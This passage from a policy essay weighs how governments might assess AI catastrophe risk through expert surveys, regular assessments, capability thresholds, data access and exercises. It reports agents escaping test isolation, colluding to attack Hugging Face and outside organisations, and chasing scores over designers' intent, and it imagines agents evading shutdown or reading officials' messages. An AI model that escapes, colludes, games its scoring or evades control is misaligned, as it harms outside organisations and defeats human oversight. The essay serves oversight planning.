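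The percentages are easy to misread because "catastrophic" covers very different things. An expert who expected huge losses from fraud and one who expected a million deaths could give the same answer. A single hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage without setting back civilisation. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when they found that some AI risks already cost more than that each year. Much of what the study counts would be closer to a "catastrophic incident" in American law than to a global catastrophe.

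The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. Some had nominated themselves, and of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. People who worry about a subject are more likely to specialise in it and to spend an hour answering questions about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their panel were specialists in AI risk without a proven record as forecasters. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but did not influence the analysis.

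Readers also cannot add the figures together. If 24 risks each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent, but only 5% if they all described the same disaster. The study's categories overlap heavily, since an AI system that helped design a biological weapon could count as either of the first two in the table. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the figures. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) nevertheless reports "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI", an overall figure the researchers had not asked the experts to estimate.

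### Is the probability low?

According to Saeri and colleagues, comparable estimates from forecasting tournaments were far lower, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, which would score 1 or 2 on the British scale. But the tournament questions were about much worse events, such as one that killed 800 million people. A 20% chance of a disaster that kills a million people or costs $100 billion is compatible with a 0.3% chance of one that kills 800 million, just as ordinary solar storms are much more common than storms like the one in 1859. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from real disagreement.

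People disagree about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or brings down the government. The article treats such short timescales as unusual even among people who fear AI most. It also gives the sceptics' case that recent progress has needed enormous spending, which may not continue, and that gains on tests are often hard to find in real use.

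Officials are divided too. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that it was highly uncertain whether people could keep control of much more capable systems. The White House has ruled out mandatory licensing, which governments require for nuclear plants and airliners, so it evidently rejects Thompson's comparison. This is a policy judgement, which doesn't show how great the White House thinks the danger is.

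"Low-probability" is therefore a poor label for AI catastrophe, and "unknown-probability" would be more accurate. The very worst outcomes may be unlikely, but nobody has shown this in the way that astronomers have for large asteroid impacts. A ten-year interval between assessments makes sense only if officials are confident that little will happen in the meantime. If a 5% chance of catastrophe over five years is even plausible, they should assess the risk more often.

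### What the 2026 break-ins add to the record

Until this year, assessors had few incidents to count. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigators reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents going back to April in which its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

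These incidents showed that AI agents can leave a test environment and attack real organisations without being told to, and that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing so, possibilities that used to be hypothetical. Their operators may be slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI established that the agents were probably its own. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Mother Jones describes the same tendency more generally, as putting a good score ahead of what the designers wanted.

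This evidence bears on the early branches of an event tree, which cover the chances that an agent exceeds its instructions, that the barriers fail and that nobody notices at once. The incidents cannot establish how often a break-in would grow into a disaster, because nobody has seen AI agents cause widespread deaths or resist a determined effort to shut them down.

They don't even give a reliable rate for break-ins. To calculate one, an assessor needs to know how many times an agent could have broken out as well as how many times it did. Four break-ins in a thousand tests would be alarming, but four in ten million might be a good safety record, and only the developers know which is closer to the truth. The agents in these tests had also been told to hack something, so they may have been more likely to attack outsiders than an agent booking flights would be.

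Researchers who study solar storms can extrapolate, at least roughly, from small events to large ones because the same physics produces both. Extrapolating from AI incidents is much harder, because the models of 2028 may fail in different ways from those of 2026, and companies will have changed their safeguards in response to earlier incidents. AI incidents are most valuable as near misses that investigators can study to find what went wrong.

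### The case for a cycle

The best reason for a standing legal duty is that present arrangements depend on who is in office, as the end of America's yearly assessments of AI in critical infrastructure showed. The duty would matter more if the current high interest in AI faded, or if a government that wanted rapid AI development found the subject unwelcome.

A shared assessment would also let the government compare AI with other dangers. Somebody in government has to decide whether the next £100 million should go on hospital supplies, spare transformers for the power grid or testing AI models. A specialist AI institute can describe what a model does, but it has no reason to compare those options. Officials who assess pandemics and AI together are also more likely to notice that AI is making another risk worse.

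The cycle would also force departments to write and test plans. If the law had required an AI plan and an exercise, FEMA would have had to fill the gap on response and recovery that the first American assessment left.

Regular reports would also build up a record of past judgements, which may be their most useful contribution on AI. Suppose an assessor gives each of 20 events a 10% chance of happening within a year. About two should happen. If eight do, Parliament or Congress will know by the following year that the assessor underestimates the danger. On a ten-year schedule, they would take a decade to find out. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating their survey over time to see how expert opinion changes as AI improves.

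### The case against

Opponents can fairly argue that any formal report on AI will be out of date by the time it is published. The 272 experts gave their last answers in November 2025, and the study came out seven months later, before the break-in at Hugging Face but well after the release of several stronger models. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it more than triples in seven. Private companies' reports have the same problem, though with a shorter delay. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation in mid-July, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

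Dependence on developers for information is a harder problem. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows that an outsider can learn a lot with a company's help, but the public can check little of it. Four METR researchers had 11 weeks of access to the company's internal test scores, training data and staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the increase to the company's use of its own AI for research.

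The estimate matters because an AI that speeds up AI research could make every later assessment go out of date sooner. But Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version. METR accepts that readers must rely on METR's judgement more than they should. One of Anthropic's founders said the missing evidence could have helped competitors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI soon published fuller data on itself and found only a small increase on a similar measure. The two companies may really differ, but outsiders can't compare them while Anthropic keeps its evidence private.

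A government assessor would be in much the same position as METR, but with less technical knowledge and probably less goodwill from the companies. If it relied on what the companies chose to share, even frequent reports could just repeat their claims with the government's authority.

Study could also take the place of action, as it largely has with EMP. A minister who faces demands to regulate AI could put off a decision each year until the next assessment. But Washington might not have done more about EMP without the research, and a published finding can embarrass a minister who ignores it. A legislature could reduce the danger of delay by requiring the government to respond to each report by a fixed date, stating what it will do or why it will do nothing.

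Dependence on developers for evidence is the most serious of these objections. Officials can publish faster and a legislature can demand a response, but neither helps if the people writing the assessment haven't seen the evidence.

### Updates when something happens

The simplest fix is to update the assessment whenever an important event occurs. A law could require a short revision within 30 days of any incident in which an AI system attacks an outside organisation. Such a law would have produced a new American assessment in August 2026 instead of leaving the 2024 version in place until 2033. Officials would need developers to report these incidents promptly, as California already requires. These updates would also come only after something had gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

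Capability thresholds are meant to give earlier warning. The 1% rule for asteroids is a good precedent, because a notice goes out without anyone first having to decide whether to be worried. For AI, a notice might go out when a model can complete a particular kind of cyberattack without help, or when it greatly speeds up AI research.

Anthropic's experience shows how a threshold can fail. The company promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached that point. METR's November estimate was almost exactly at that threshold, with a range extending well above and below it. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the company had already crossed it. Thresholds are easier to apply to asteroids because astronomers in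 many countries can calculate the same orbit from the same observations.

Officials could partly solve this by starting an update whenever the plausible range includes the threshold, instead of waiting for the uncertainty to go away. That rule would cause some false alarms, but each would take only a few weeks of analysts' time. It would be a much worse rule for shutting down a laboratory, where a mistake could be very expensive. The threshold must also apply to models that companies use internally, because the acceleration at Anthropic was hard to see in its public models alone.

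### Monitoring between full reports

Continuous monitoring would keep the evidence current between full assessments. An institute could publish a short note every three months on test results, incidents and changes in how people use AI, and the full report could compare AI with other hazards every year or two. At a four-month doubling time, each note would be at most about 1.7-fold out of date when the next one appeared.

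METR has tried something similar across several companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes assessing each developer's risk of losing control of its AI at regular intervals and combining the results into public assessments of the whole industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first pilot, which covered one month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Assessing companies is sensible because the same model can be fairly safe at one and dangerous at another, depending on what it is allowed to do and who monitors it.

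A monitoring scheme tends to track what is easy to measure. Test scores are available every month, but nobody has a monthly figure for how far people are handing important decisions to machines. Frequent notes may also get less attention than one formal report, because no single note obliges a minister to appear before a committee. Monitoring therefore works better as a supplement to a deadline than as a replacement for it.

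### Compelled access to developers' data

A legal right to developers' data would address the most serious objection. Officials could see test results for unreleased models, records of near misses, and the number of tests in which no break-in occurred. They need that last figure to calculate how often break-ins occur. OpenAI has itself argued that AI companies should have to track and publicly report how much AI is speeding up their research.

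There is some evidence that outside reviewers with access to non-public material reach different conclusions from the companies. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May, using non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support it. This finding does not show that the risk was high, but a government that took the company's report at face value would have been more confident than the evidence allowed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

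Even if the law compelled companies to give officials access, the officials could not publish everything they saw. A reasonable compromise is a law that lets them see everything but requires them to publish their conclusions, how confident they are in them, and a description of what they withheld. Officials would also need staff who understood the data, most of whom could earn far more at the companies. METR disclosed that one author of its Anthropic report had received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR has since tightened its rules, and a public inspectorate would need similar ones.

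A country can also compel only the companies under its jurisdiction. This limits Britain much more than the United States, where the obstacle is mainly political.

### Exercises on common consequences

Exercises could avoid much of the forecasting problem by starting with the damage. Organisers might simulate a two-week failure of electricity, payments and hospital records in several cities without telling participants the cause. Plans that worked would also help after a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they would stay useful even if the AI in the scenario were out of date by the day of the exercise. The United States law on global catastrophic risk already requires an exercise based on the catastrophic incident annex, and that exercise would suit this approach.

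Some problems would arise only if AI had caused the damage. After a solar storm, engineers can repair a transformer and expect it to stay repaired. AI agents that were still active might attack the same system again by a different route, or read the messages in which officials discussed what to do. Shutting down one data centre might not be enough, so participants would need a way to confirm that no copies of the AI were running elsewhere. Organisers could add these complications halfway through, once participants had begun restoring services.

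Exercises of this kind would not prepare a government for people gradually giving up control to AI systems, because that emergency would not begin on a particular day. They also would not make an attack less likely. AI exercises could easily start too late in the emergency, as Exercise Cygnus did. An exercise would test prevention better if it began when a company's test results first looked wrong and its managers had not yet decided whether to tell anyone.
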